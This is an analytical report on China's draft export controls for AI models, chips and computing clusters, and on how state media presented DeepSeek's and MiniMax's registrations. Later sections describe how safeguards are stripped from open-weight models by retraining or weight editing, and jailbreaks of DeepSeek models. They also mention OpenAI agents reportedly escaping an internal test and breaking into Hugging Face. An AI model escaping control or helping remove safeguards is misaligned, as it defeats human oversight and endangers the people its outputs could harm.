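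The draft would ban an agent's technology, rather than restrict it, if the agent meets the performance thresholds and specifically or mainly serves critical information infrastructure, the defence industry, core government work or similarly sensitive settings. Yuyuan Tantian says the principle is that the same technology should face stricter rules depending on where and for whom it is used.

The words "specially or mainly" limit the ban considerably. An agent built to manage the national power grid would probably be prohibited, even if the foreign buyer only wanted it for a factory. A general office agent that some ministries happen to use would remain restricted, because government work is not its main purpose. Cases in between are harder, such as when a company adapts a general agent for the army and later wants to license the original abroad. An agent for sensitive uses that falls below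 the thresholds would not come under this ban, though other Chinese laws might still stop its export.

### Chips and computing clusters

The chip entries cover the design of AI processors, flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off) and the working memory that feeds the processor. Rong says the criteria include manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, the ability to do floating-point arithmetic, and advanced ways of packaging and bonding chips together. Stan adds that the controls would cover AI chips built by stacking, known as 2.5D and 3D designs.

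These thresholds are much lower, relative to the world's best, than the ones for models. Leading manufacturers passed 14 nanometres about a decade ago. Rong also considers the bar low and expects the rule to cover the core designs of most leading Chinese chip companies, including Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon, Horizon Robotics and the memory maker CXMT. They could still sell finished chips abroad, but would need a licence to sell the design drawings or intellectual property. Rong thinks the main aim is to keep foreign investors from acquiring these through joint ventures.

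The threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 accelerator cards, the circuit boards that carry AI chips. The restricted technologies include high-speed links between chips, methods for continuing a training run when some machines fail, software that schedules communication across the cluster, and ways of combining different types of chip. Failures are routine at this scale. If each card failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have five or six failures a day, and each one might stop the whole run without good recovery software.

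In Rong's reading, a Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete computing centre of this size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of the software that manages one.

### Which entry could apply to DeepSeek and MiniMax?

Training compute is the least likely reason either company registered. Training on protected data is also an unlikely reason, because both companies registered to release or license their technology abroad, and a developer that had used such data would have good reason to keep the weights in China.

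Of the model tests, the top-ten test is the most likely to apply to DeepSeek. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is already public, so a registration would make more sense for a successor. Whether the draft covered a successor of similar size would probably depend on the model's rank, but one only 25% larger would also meet the size test.

If DeepSeek registered its DeepInfer software instead, the most likely reason is the cluster entries. Software for running a very large model has to schedule communication among many chips, which is close to one of the restricted technologies. However, that entry seems to cover only technology designed for clusters of 10,000 cards, and it is uncertain whether DeepInfer is.

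Size seems even less likely to be the reason MiniMax registered. Its M1 model has 456 billion parameters, twice as many as M2, and a new model would have to be more than four times as large as M1 to reach 2 trillion. The company could have registered because it expected an unreleased model to enter the top ten. It also designed M2 for coding and agent work, so the thresholds for planning or tool use might apply to agent software it licenses with a model.

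The draft might also cover MiniMax's speech and video models. They have ranked near the top of public leaderboards in their fields, where there are fewer strong competitors than among language models. If the ministries count a speech or video generator as a "large model" and accept specialised leaderboards as mainstream evaluations, MiniMax could meet the top-ten test without having one of the world's ten best language models.

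## Which ways of supplying a model abroad would be controlled?

Under the draft, Chinese developers could keep selling foreigners online access to even their most capable models without an export licence. They would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad or to publish the weights of a new one. The simplified automatic licence would be enough for an open release, and usually for installing a model on the developer's own servers abroad. The full licensing procedure would mostly affect private deals in which a foreign company receives unpublished weights.

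### The ministry's test

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that control over each of the many ways Chinese companies take AI abroad depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that the rules manage the export of technology rather than the technology itself. A developer could therefore build a model with 3 trillion parameters and use it in China without export paperwork. It would need a licence only to send the model or its core parts abroad.

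The test follows the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, which define a technology export as a transfer from inside China to outside it through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. Chinese trade rules normally treat Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as "outside" (*jingwai*), so a data centre in Hong Kong would count as abroad.

The spokesperson's answer was about the period after the revised Catalogue takes effect. Until then, a company has to check whether its export fits one of the four situations for registration in Announcement No. 48, and the result can differ from the spokesperson's answer.

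The test also applies only to the Catalogue. China controls dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, under a separate Export Control Law. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun explain in *AI Companies Going Abroad (Part 3)* that the two systems operate in parallel and do not fully overlap. A service that needs no licence under the Catalogue could in principle still need one under that law.

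### Online services and on-device versions

The spokesperson put four kinds of supply outside the controls on large models, even when the company uses a restricted model to provide them:

- API calls
- apps and web pages
- software as a service, such as an online accounting program with a model built in
- lightweight versions that run on the user's own device

In the first three ways, the weights stay on the provider's servers and the user receives only answers. A foreign developer can still copy some of the model's ability by collecting millions of answers and training another model to imitate them. The ministry does not count this as an export of the model.

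Lightweight versions are harder to reconcile with the test, since a file of weights does end up on a phone abroad. The likely explanation is that the file does not contain the restricted model. Even when heavily compressed, to half a byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, and a good phone has perhaps 16 gigabytes of memory. The developer therefore has to supply a far smaller model, often one trained to imitate the large one. Such a model would be well below the size threshold and probably outside the world's top ten. But the spokesperson gave no size limit for "lightweight", so it is unclear whether a compressed model for a powerful workstation would be controlled.

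The exclusion covers services that use *restricted* models. The spokesperson did not say whether foreigners could use a prohibited model, such as one trained on core data, through an API. The weights would stay in China, which suggests that foreigners could, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that without asking.

Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura thinks Beijing would rather have companies sell foreigners access to the technology while keeping the research and intellectual property in China. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) repeats his comment to Reuters. His view fits the treatment of online services well, but it fits open-source releases less well because the developer gives the intellectual property away.

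### Installing a model on computers abroad

Deploying a restricted model locally overseas would count as an export, whoever owns the computers. The spokesperson added that a company may get an automatic licence where the risk is "relatively controllable", and gave deployment on the company's own overseas cloud as an example. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can keep customers from accessing the weights, whereas a customer's engineers can usually copy them if the model is installed on the customer's machines.

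It is unclear what counts as a company's own cloud. Alibaba and Tencent have cloud businesses with data centres abroad, while smaller developers generally rent servers from a Chinese or foreign cloud company. If a company has to own the hardware, the simplified route will favour large companies like these two. If it only has to control who can log in and read the files, most developers could use the route. This looser reading is possible because the spokesperson mentioned the company's own cloud only as an example of controllable risk.

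Researchers at major Chinese AI labs have been seeking guidance on whether the rules cover training or running models on servers abroad that belong to foreign companies, according to Reuters reporting in EconoTimes.

Training abroad is harder to classify. A developer that trains a model in a rented Malaysian data centre creates the weights there, so it does not export them from China. But it has to send its training code to Malaysia, and the draft reportedly covers source code as well as weights. The developer might also copy the finished weights back to Hangzhou and later license them to a customer in Dubai. The ministry has not explained whether weights created abroad and brought into China would need a licence to leave.

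### Publishing the weights

In Announcement No. 48, the ministries exclude AI technology that has *already* entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. "Public domain" here just means publicly available. (In copyright law it means that nobody holds the rights, which isn't true of most open-weight models.)

A new model's weights are not public before release, so the exclusion can't cover the release itself. The spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the technology exports that would qualify for an automatic licence, which implies that the ministry regards it as an export. Token Runner also concludes that new open-source releases are not exempt. The first publication of a restricted model's weights would therefore be an export. After that, others could copy and use the weights without a Chinese licence.

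The ministry probably means the controls to cover any open release that people abroad can download, wherever the developer hosts the file. Hugging Face is an American company, so a developer in Hangzhou that uploads weights to it is plainly sending them abroad. If uploading to ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese equivalent, counted as a purely domestic act, the developer could release the weights there first and then post them on Hugging Face without a licence, because they would already be public. The ministry is unlikely to accept this.

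There is a larger gap in how the rules treat academic papers. The exclusion covers methods that a paper has already made public, but the spokesperson did not list a paper's first publication among the simplified exports. Chinese labs often publish detailed technical reports with their models, including explanations of how they keep large clusters running. Under a literal reading of the rules, a lab could need a full licence to describe a restricted method in a journal, but only an automatic one to release the software that uses it. This is probably an oversight, and the ministries could fix it with a few words in the final text.

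It is unclear whether a model whose release is only partly open has entered the public domain, as the ministries use the term. Some developers make people apply for access before they can download a model, and Tencent has published models under a licence that excludes users in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The question matters most to a company that wants to pass the weights to someone the original terms exclude.

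### Other exports with easier treatment

The spokesperson named four more kinds of AI export that would qualify for automatic licences or similar measures:

- **Computing centres abroad that a Chinese company builds and runs itself.** Without this, a company might need a full licence to use its own cluster software in its own overseas data centre.
- **Chip fabrication abroad.** A chip designer has to send its detailed design to the factory that makes the chip. Since the draft would restrict many advanced designs, even an order to a foreign factory could otherwise need a full licence.
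- **Joint research that uses resources abroad.** The spokesperson did not define these resources. They might include foreign laboratories, staff or computers.
- **Work on international standards.** Engineers often have to disclose how their technology works when they propose it as part of a standard.

Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, would get "more convenience and support" for exports needed for training and other capacity-building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. The spokesperson did not say whether this means automatic licences, faster reviews or something else.

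Like any other licence, an automatic licence presumably can't authorise the export of prohibited technology. For example, a developer could not use the open-source route to release a model trained on core data.

### Six cases

The table shows how the rules would apply to six common situations. It assumes that the model meets one of the draft's thresholds for restriction, that the developer used no core data, and that the existing Catalogue does not cover the technology.

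| Case | Until the revised Catalogue takes effect | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian firm uses a model in China by API | Almost certainly no registration | No licence |
| A developer posts new weights on Hugging Face | Register before posting | Automatic licence |
| An American host serves weights that are already public | No registration | No licence |
| A developer installs a closed model on a foreign telecom company's servers | Register before delivery | Full licence |
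| A developer runs a closed model on its own servers in Singapore | Probably register | Probably an automatic licence |
| A start-up sells itself to a foreign owner | Register before the sale | Unclear, but a full licence if restricted technology goes to the buyer |

The Brazilian firm's API subscription probably doesn't require registration. Licensing technology in China for use abroad does, and a broad reading could include the subscription because the firm is abroad and pays to use technology in China. But the ministries give the licensing of intellectual property as their example, and an API customer normally buys a service. If the provider answers the firm's requests from servers in Singapore, the provider has to deal with the rules on those servers, but the firm still has nothing to do.

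To release new weights on Hugging Face, a developer for now registers and then uploads them, because the automatic licence does not exist yet. MiniMax set the precedent by registering for open-source release.

**The American host** downloads the file from a public site, and no restricted technology leaves China when it does. The Chinese developer may not know about the download. This would change if the developer privately gave the host an improved version of the model or unpublished software for running it faster, because the developer would then be exporting something that isn't public.

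The draft would change the telecom company's case most. Telecom companies, banks and governments often want a model on their own servers so that customer data stays on site. At present, the developer can deliver the weights once it has registered the deal. Under the draft, it would need the full two-stage licence, which could take 45 working days.

A telecom company in a member country of the World AI Cooperation Organization might have an easier time if the project counted as capacity-building. The developer could also offer to encrypt the weights inside a sealed server it controls remotely, and argue that the risk is as controllable as on its own cloud. Neither argument is certain to work.

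If a local subsidiary runs the servers in Singapore, the parent company is probably licensing its technology for use abroad and should register. If the parent rents the space and runs the servers itself, it has no buyer or licensee, and the arrangement doesn't clearly fit any of the three specific situations in the announcement. Registering would still be safer, because the ministry's later test plainly covers the transfer. Under the draft, the developer's chance of an automatic licence would depend on whether the ministry accepts the servers as the developer's own cloud.

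The interim rules cover a foreign takeover of a start-up even if every file stays in China. The ministry's test for the final Catalogue is whether technology leaves the country. If the buyer acquires the shares but leaves the staff and the weights in Shanghai, no file has moved, although the new owner could order someone to send one abroad the next day.

Existing practice suggests that regulators would consider more than where the files are. Liu and colleagues wrote that Chinese officials had shifted towards judging whether technology has left the country in substance, and that since 2025 they had examined more than changes of ownership. A foreign buyer may also need to pass a separate security review of the investment. Beijing used such a review to block the sale of the AI agent company Manus, according to the policy briefing *Standardising Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents*.

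Oddly, a developer would need a full review to give its weights to one foreign company under a confidential contract, as in the telecom case, but only an automatic licence to give them to everybody, as in the Hugging Face case. The difference exists because Beijing wants to encourage open source, but the private deal is surely easier to supervise.

It also suggests that the developer could avoid the full licence by publishing the weights on terms that forbid commercial use, then selling the telecom company permission to use them commercially. The technology would already be public when the two companies signed. The developer would lose its secrets and some of its bargaining power, so few developers would do this with their best model. It might be worthwhile for an older model, unless the ministries decide that a non-commercial release is not open source.

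### How automatic is an automatic licence?

The spokesperson said that the simplified measures would "basically" allow companies to export as soon as they report (*ji bao ji chu*). This was a promise of speed in most cases, but the spokesperson gave no deadline and did not say whether officials could reject an application.

The automatic licences that China has long used to track certain imported goods offer a rough guide. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures, officials must grant such a licence in all cases, within 10 working days if the application is complete. If the ministries followed the same rules here, they could not refuse a developer or keep one with a complete application waiting longer than that. But the agreement doesn't apply to technology exports, and the ministries have not promised to follow it.

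A two-week wait would inconvenience developers, but only slightly if they could apply while still testing a model. Whether the ministry could refuse a licence matters much more. If it could, the automatic licence could become the draft's most important control on open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after publication. Otherwise, the ministry would get advance notice of every open release of a restricted model but could not use the licence to stop one.

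Officials might want to keep some power to refuse releases. A top model that is good at programming is often also good at finding security holes and could help an attacker write malicious code. If officials disliked a planned release, they could argue that the model falls under the draft's ban on malicious-code techniques and so does not qualify for any licence. This would stretch an entry that seems to be about specialised attack tools, but the ministry's stated concern about criminals and armed groups also applies to capable general models.

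The word "automatic" and the spokesperson's stated support for open source suggest that the ministry would seldom refuse a licence. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax are weak evidence on this point because the licences do not exist yet.

### Modified copies, updates and support

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more on specialised material. A foreign bank that fine-tunes public weights on its own computers exports nothing from China. If the bank instead sends its data to a Chinese provider and uses the resulting model through an API, the fine-tuned weights stay in China, so this should count as a service.

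The difficult case is when a Chinese developer fine-tunes its own public model in China for the bank and then delivers the result. Almost everything in the file comes from training whose results are already public, but the adapted weights are new and private. If the model has more than 2 trillion parameters, a literal reading would make it restricted technology again.

The developer could avoid sending the whole model. A common way to fine-tune is to keep the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, called an adapter, that often has less than 1% as many parameters (under 20 billion for a model with 2 trillion). The developer could send only the adapter, and the bank could download the public model and combine the two. The adapter alone is far below the size threshold and is useless without the model, so the ministry might well decide not to control it. That would be less likely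 if the developer had trained the adapter on important data, because the rule on important data applies regardless of size.

Updates could be a bigger practical problem for the telecom company. Developers release improved models every few months, and a customer with a multi-year contract will expect them. During the interim period, each new version would generally need its own registration. If the final rules also require a new licence for each version, reviews of up to nine weeks each would leave the customer with an older model than the one on the public API for much of the year. A single licence covering a series of updates would solve this, but officials would have to approve models that did not exist yet.

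Support contracts could also be controlled, because engineers can transfer technology by explaining it. The spokesperson said that solar exporters must apply for a technology export licence if they install, adjust, improve or upgrade a production line carrying the listed technology, but made no matching statement about AI. Under the ministry's test, routine help such as restarting a failed server seems not to need a licence. Teaching a customer's engineers unpublished methods for running a model across 10,000 chips could be an export of restricted cluster technology, even if the model is free to download.

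## How did state media present the news?

State media presented the two registrations as proof that Chinese AI companies could keep doing business abroad. Yuyuan Tantian put the news near the top of a long defence of the draft, and other Chinese outlets then spread the message that companies had a working way to comply. Most of the account's description of the rules matches the official texts, but it omits that companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad. Its argument that open models make AI easier to govern is partly right but leaves out the main risks of releasing weights.

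### Who runs Yuyuan Tantian?

Yuyuan Tantian belongs to China Media Group, the state broadcaster that includes CCTV and answers to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Its name is a pun on Yuyuantan, a park near CCTV's old headquarters in Beijing, and the Chinese word for "chatting", which sounds like *tantian*. A narrator called Tan Zhu explains policy in a conversational tone and often reports news without giving a source.

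The account became known for its coverage of trade disputes, where some of its reports anticipated official positions. On 1 May 2025, at the height of that year's tariff fight, it reported that Washington had approached China through several channels to ask for talks. The commerce ministry confirmed the approaches the next day, and the two governments met in Geneva about a week later. That August, the account attacked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, as unsafe and outdated, and reminded readers that customers could choose not to buy it. The press reported that month that Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

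On 13 October 2026, nine days before the AI post, the account covered trade talks with the European Union. In the title, it asked what the "so-called" halving of hybrid-car exports was about, and it worded the AI post's title the same way. This wording suits a rebuttal because it names an alarming claim and implies that the truth is less dramatic.

Exporters have to obey Announcement No. 48, which has a legal basis and was issued by the commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control. A Yuyuan Tantian post has no legal force, and a company that relied on one and broke the rules would have a poor defence. But the account can be blunter than a ministry, especially about the United States, and the government can disown what it writes.

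Xinhua's reporting falls between the two. In Xie and Huang's 16 October summary, nearly every sentence about the rules comes from the commerce ministry's spokesperson, and the reporters add no argument of their own.

Foreign outlets sometimes miss these differences. ChinaTechNews.com credited the account's explanation of the rules to "Chinese authorities". Stan more carefully called it an account affiliated with CCTV and noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the post. Given the account's record, its reports of what officials are doing deserve some trust even when it names no source, but its arguments are advocacy for the government's position.

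### A closing door and business as usual

The account first asked whether China was about to block AI exports. It then asked why a country that preaches open technology would suddenly restrict AI, and whether policy was changing direction. The next sentence, in bold, gives the news about DeepSeek and MiniMax. This answer is concrete and easy to remember, but it doesn't settle much, because the two companies had completed an interim registration and the worry was about the licences that would follow.

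The account relied on Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, a colleague at Dacheng, to describe how officials had prepared the draft. They said the published draft reflected many of the concerns and suggestions that companies had raised in meetings. The account quoted no company to confirm this. The lawyers had direct knowledge because they were in the discussions, but lawyers who advise exporters also have reason to stay on good terms with the ministry.

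The account also pointed out that the ministry had spent longer explaining what it would leave alone than what it would control. This is true of the spokesperson's answers on AI. The spokesperson named two controlled techniques and one controlled way of supplying a model, but four ways of supplying a model that fall outside the controls and at least six kinds of export that get easier treatment. The account concluded that the Catalogue is mainly about drawing boundaries. That doesn't follow, because a spokesperson who wants to prevent alarm will naturally talk more about the exemptions, whereas the annex to the announcement sets out 23 AI technologies for control.

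The account then described what the rules control, naming three main concerns: protected data, sensitive uses, and the chips and links behind large computing clusters. It mentioned the thresholds for large language models only much later in the post, as an example of how clear the rules are, although those thresholds are the part most likely to affect a company like DeepSeek.

The text does not mention AI-written malicious code. The spokesperson had used it to illustrate the first reason for controlling AI, keeping the technology safe and under human control. Leaving it out made the draft look more like ordinary trade administration and removed an awkward fact from the account's later argument about safety.

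The account then wrote, in Stan's translation, that "AI companies can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". This is a fair summary of the draft for a company that sells API access, but it is wrong, or at least premature, for one that installs its best model on a foreign bank's servers. The spokesperson had said in one paragraph that such local deployment would fall under the controls and that online services and on-device versions would not. The account repeated the exclusions twice but left out the sentence about local deployment, while Xie and Huang kept both parts.

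### How the post compares with the official texts

The table sorts the main claims by source. The last column shows whether the ministries had already made each claim when they published the draft.

| Claim by the account | Basis | In the texts of 16 October? |
|---|---|---|
| API calls, apps and similar services are outside the controls | Spokesperson, almost word for word | Yes |
| Companies can export the great majority of AI technology freely | Spokesperson, almost word for word | Yes |
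| Officials consulted leading companies beforehand | Spokesperson, with changes | Yes |
| The draft bans models trained on core data and advanced agents for sensitive uses | Annex to Announcement No. 48 | Yes |
| Officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026 | No named source | No |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered | No named source | No |
| Officials took up many of the companies' suggestions | Two Dacheng lawyers | Only in part |
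| The rules will not upset companies' plans abroad | Liu Hongmei's opinion | No |
| Open source spreads the ability to govern AI | The account's own argument | No |

The consultation with companies was therefore already known, but the account described it slightly differently. The spokesperson had said that research institutes and industry bodies assessed the proposals, and that officials listened to the views of major companies. The account said the leading companies took part in the assessment themselves, which makes the draft sound more like a joint product of government and industry.

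The date when work began seems to be new. It fits both the lawyers' comparison with a first draft from a few months earlier and the July Reuters report about talks with large developers.

Liu Hongmei's opinion needs the most caution. A company can apply for a licence to export restricted technology, but officials can refuse an ordinary application, and a weeks-long review could upset the company's plans. The account mentioned neither point. It used her comment as confirmation that China encourages openness and told companies they could stay calm.

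The account also gave readers little practical help. It described registration as a temporary way for officials to learn about demand for exports, but did not explain which transactions require it or mention that it covers exports already under way. Developers who read only this post could not tell whether they had to register. The post reported that two large companies had registered models, but did not name them or say whether those models would need licences later.

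### The contrast with the United States

In the second part of the post, the account set China's approach against two American ones. The first sorts countries by how sensitive they are, as in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 on advanced chips and some model weights. The second builds a bloc of democracies that controls the AI supply chain and isolates rivals, a strategy that the account attributed to the head of the American developer Anthropic. (Washington abandoned the framework in May 2025, and the second example is an executive's proposal.)

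The account wrote that China controls the act of exporting rather than the technology, and uses criteria that anyone can measure. It later called these criteria "non-discriminatory".

The account's own summary of the draft weakens this contrast. A few paragraphs earlier, it listed extra convenience for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, as a point in the draft's favour. Such a preference treats countries differently. It is much milder than a blacklist, since companies could still apply to export to other countries, but exporters would have to check which group a customer's country belongs to.

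### Does open source make AI easier to govern?

The most ambitious part of the post is an argument about safety:

1. Rules with objective criteria work only if people can independently check how risky a model is.
2. The United States assumes that AI is safe only while a few hold it.
3. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, but testing one does not, so research institutes and government departments can test models they could never have built.
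4. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is no longer a complete black box, and small teams around the world can build safety tools for it cheaply.

From this the account concluded that the technical problem can be solved, and that governments can therefore write more precise rules.

State media had been promoting open models since the summer. On 28 July Yuyuan Tantian published *Open-Sourcing Models Breaks Western Bias*, and CCTV News's *Chinese Open-Source Models to the Rescue Overseas* (2026) followed on 7 August. CCTV News compared a closed model to a restaurant meal and an open one to the recipe with all the ingredients, which diners may change and resell. Somewhat oddly, the October post used this enthusiasm for open models to defend export controls.

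**The cost of testing.** The account is right about this, and a rough calculation shows by how much. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it processes:

testing compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Take the earlier example of a model with 50 billion active parameters, which needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A tester who gives it 10,000 tasks of 10,000 tokens each would use:

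2 × (50 × 10^9) × (10^8) = 10^19 FLOP

That is roughly a millionth of the training compute. Even a thousand times as much testing would use about 0.1%. The people are often the expensive part. A tester may need biologists to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work, or a realistic computer network for the model to attack. Still, a university or a medium-sized government could afford a serious programme.

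Tampering is cheap for the same reason. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can train the model again to undo this. With 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the retraining would take:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (10^7) = 3 × 10^18 FLOP

This is less compute than the test requires. So if small teams have enough compute to check an open model, many of them also have enough to remove its safeguards.

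Researchers have removed the safeguards from one generation of open-weight models after another, including models released in 2025 and 2026. Hobbyists often post "uncensored" copies soon after a major release. Some make them without retraining the model, by finding the pattern in its internal calculations that goes with refusing and editing the weights to suppress it. The safeguards may also be weak to begin with. In September 2025, American government testers reported that DeepSeek's models obeyed most openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, and did so far more often than the American models they compared. Those testers work for a rival government, but outside researchers had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1 earlier that year.

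Researchers have made some progress on safeguards that last. In 2025 they filtered dangerous biology out of the training data of small models, and the models then resisted much more retraining than usual, because a model can't easily produce information it never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt, and filtering works less well for hacking, because hacking skills overlap so much with ordinary programming.

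A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in an API-only model can switch the model off, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The account omitted this point, which is important to the argument. Cheap testing helps most before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.

Testing before release doesn't require open weights. A developer can give outside testers API access or let them work with the weights on its own premises. Open release lets far more people look for problems, study the model's internals, and repeat each other's experiments on an identical copy, but these benefits come only after the weights are released, which can't be undone.

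The interim rules do little to connect testing with release. The ministries' list of registration details in Announcement No. 48 does not include safety test results. The draft's limits for large models are based on compute, size and rank, and none directly measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power station.

CCTV News's August article contains a better example for the account's side than anything in the October post. An OpenAI model had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face. The leading American models couldn't handle the malicious code from the attack, so the testers used a Chinese open model to trace what had happened. The open model plainly helped the defenders because it could work with malicious code when others would not, but an attacker can download the same model and use it to carry out attacks.

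The spokesperson's answers of 16 October seem to show more concern about this than the account did. The spokesperson warned about AI attack tools reaching non-state actors or malicious entities, and called on countries to deal jointly with the spread of AI technology and the risk of losing control of it. Open release is the easiest way for a capable model to reach such groups. The ministries still propose treating it more leniently, probably because they value China's position in open-source AI. That choice is defensible, but the account presented it as if it involved no trade-off.

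### From routine work to national capability

The account repeated the ministry's description of the revision as routine work, but at the end of the post it gave the revision a much larger purpose. It wrote that China used to be mainly on the defensive against foreign technology blockades, but now leads in more and more fields and has to learn to manage its own technology. The important thing, it said, was therefore to turn technology trade management into a finely run "national capability", rather than to control a few particular technologies.

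According to the account, this would help China in two ways. Regulators could identify and stop dangerous transfers within complicated global business networks, including sensitive technology that leaves the country disguised as commercial cooperation. China could also influence international rules by offering its standards as a reference and discussing the limits of AI governance in multilateral bodies. If other countries adopted or linked up with the Chinese system, China would gain a stronger institutional voice in what the account called the global technology contest.

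The spokesperson took a much more modest tone, saying that major economies already had various export controls and that China was drawing on common international practice. The account instead suggested that other countries might draw on China's practice.

This ending also fits poorly with the beginning. The account first reassured companies that business would continue, then praised a system for intercepting some of it. Both can be true, because only a few exports would be restricted. But the ending matters as much as the opening to a foreign customer who wants to know whether a Chinese supplier will be able to deliver. The account concluded that security and open cooperation can coexist within one system, and called the Catalogue only a small step towards filling gaps in how China manages technology trade.

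### The second post and the "compliance route"

In its second post, on 23 October, Yuyuan Tantian reported that foreign internet users had called for other Chinese developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax. Neither the Reuters story on AsiaOne nor the later Chinese coverage gives the number of users or names any of them.

Such comments are plausible, because people who run models on their own computers often ask companies to publish more weights. But few of them are likely to have strong views about a form in a Chinese ministry's computer system. The account treated their wish for more free models as support for following the two companies, which made a new administrative duty sound like something users had been waiting for.

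The reassuring parts of the first post spread fastest. Yicai ran a news flash 44 minutes after the time stamp on Upstream News's copy of the post. The flash kept the question about a change of policy, the sentence about the two companies and the remark that the ministry had explained more about what it would not control. It left out the list of what the rules would control and the arguments about America, safety and international rules. Its headline did not mention registration.

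Other outlets reprinted the whole post. On the afternoon of 23 October it appeared on the websites of *Shaanxi Daily*, an official provincial newspaper, and of a news group in Yantai, a city in Shandong. Wallstreetcn, a financial news site, put the sentence about business continuing as usual in bold. *Shaanxi Daily* instead bolded the phrases about national capability and cutting off dangerous transfers. Both put the news about DeepSeek and MiniMax in bold.

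Over the next few days, financial journalists presented the clearance as a "compliance route". Cailian Press reported on 24 October that a clear and predictable channel would strengthen foreign users' confidence in Chinese models. An unnamed analyst at a large brokerage told the outlet that tight control of sensitive technology had made the path for general-purpose open models clearer. The analyst added that many foreign customers had held back because of compliance risks.

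Two days later, *DeepSeek and MiniMax Complete Registration to Take AI Models Overseas* (Ke, 2026), a morning briefing for the newspaper *National Business Daily*, made the same points. Its sentence about a clear and predictable channel is nearly identical to Cailian Press's, so the two articles are probably not independent evidence. The analyst's remark is different in Ke's version, which says that the draft itself had made many foreign customers hold back and that the registrations had turned uncertainty into certainty. Neither article names a customer who had waited.

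Ke also called the two registrations a template that other companies could copy, although neither DeepSeek nor MiniMax has published its filing. The word "template" also suggests that this route will stay open, but the registration scheme is temporary.

A month after the draft, *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, was still praising open release. Its article *Chinese Large Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026), dated 21 November, cites industry ministry figures of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. It opens with Moonshot AI's publication of the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it describes as the largest open model in the world. CCTV News had reported that the earlier Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, so the new model must be well above the draft's 2 trillion limit. Its release is better evidence than any of the October commentary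 that Chinese developers could still give away very large models while the interim rules were in force.

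## Why did Beijing propose the controls?

The commerce ministry cited safety and routine upkeep. Since the Manus case at the start of the year, however, Beijing had been trying to stop Chinese AI companies, chip designs and unpublished know-how from passing to foreign owners, and the draft fits that effort better than the stated reasons. Fear of dangerous AI, bargaining with Washington and wanting to know what companies export probably played some part too. Officials also wanted to keep promoting open models, which helps explain why they left the summer's strictest ideas out of the draft.

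### The official reasons

The ministry's spokesperson gave two reasons for adding the AI technologies, and Xie and Huang set out both in full. The first was to keep AI safe and controllable, and the spokesperson gave the ban on malicious-code techniques as an example. The Associated Press, in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), quotes the English version of this aim as "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

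The second reason was to encourage open source and sharing. This is a strange reason for a new control, and it explains the exemptions rather than the control itself.

The spokesperson also said the whole revision was routine and aimed at no country. Revising the Catalogue is routine, since the ministries have done it several times since 2001, but this revision is unusually large. It would add 40 technologies, while the previous one, in July 2025, added only one, for making battery cathode materials.

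Much of the safety language had already appeared in Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026), an article about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. The website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published it on 24 July. Zhong called for firm safety limits, action against misuse, and AI that always stays under human control, in nearly the same Chinese words that the spokesperson used in October. The article also includes the phrase about encouraging open source and sharing. Zhong and the spokesperson were probably both borrowing from Xi Jinping, who had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai a week before the article appeared that countries should stay open and take the risks seriously. The official reasons therefore show that the draft was in line with Xi's position, but they are weaker evidence of why officials began the work,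 since they began it before the speech.

### How policy tightened in 2026

Manus, an AI agent from a Chinese start-up, attracted wide attention in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Within two weeks several Chinese ministries had opened an investigation, according to Rong. In April 2026 the foreign investment security review office of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

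Rong describes the plan as developing technology in China, packaging it in a Singapore shell company and selling it to an American giant. "Shell" seems unfair, since by Rong's own account the company had moved its headquarters and core staff. But that move is probably what worried officials most, because other founders could have copied it.

Officials also tried to keep AI staff from leaving. Bloomberg reported in May that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). An engineer who has helped train a model knows a lot that isn't in its weights, such as which experiments failed.

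In early June the government issued outbound investment rules that tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. The rules took effect on 1 July. Rong sees them and the Catalogue as a pair. The investment rules govern what companies do with their staff and shares, and the Catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets.

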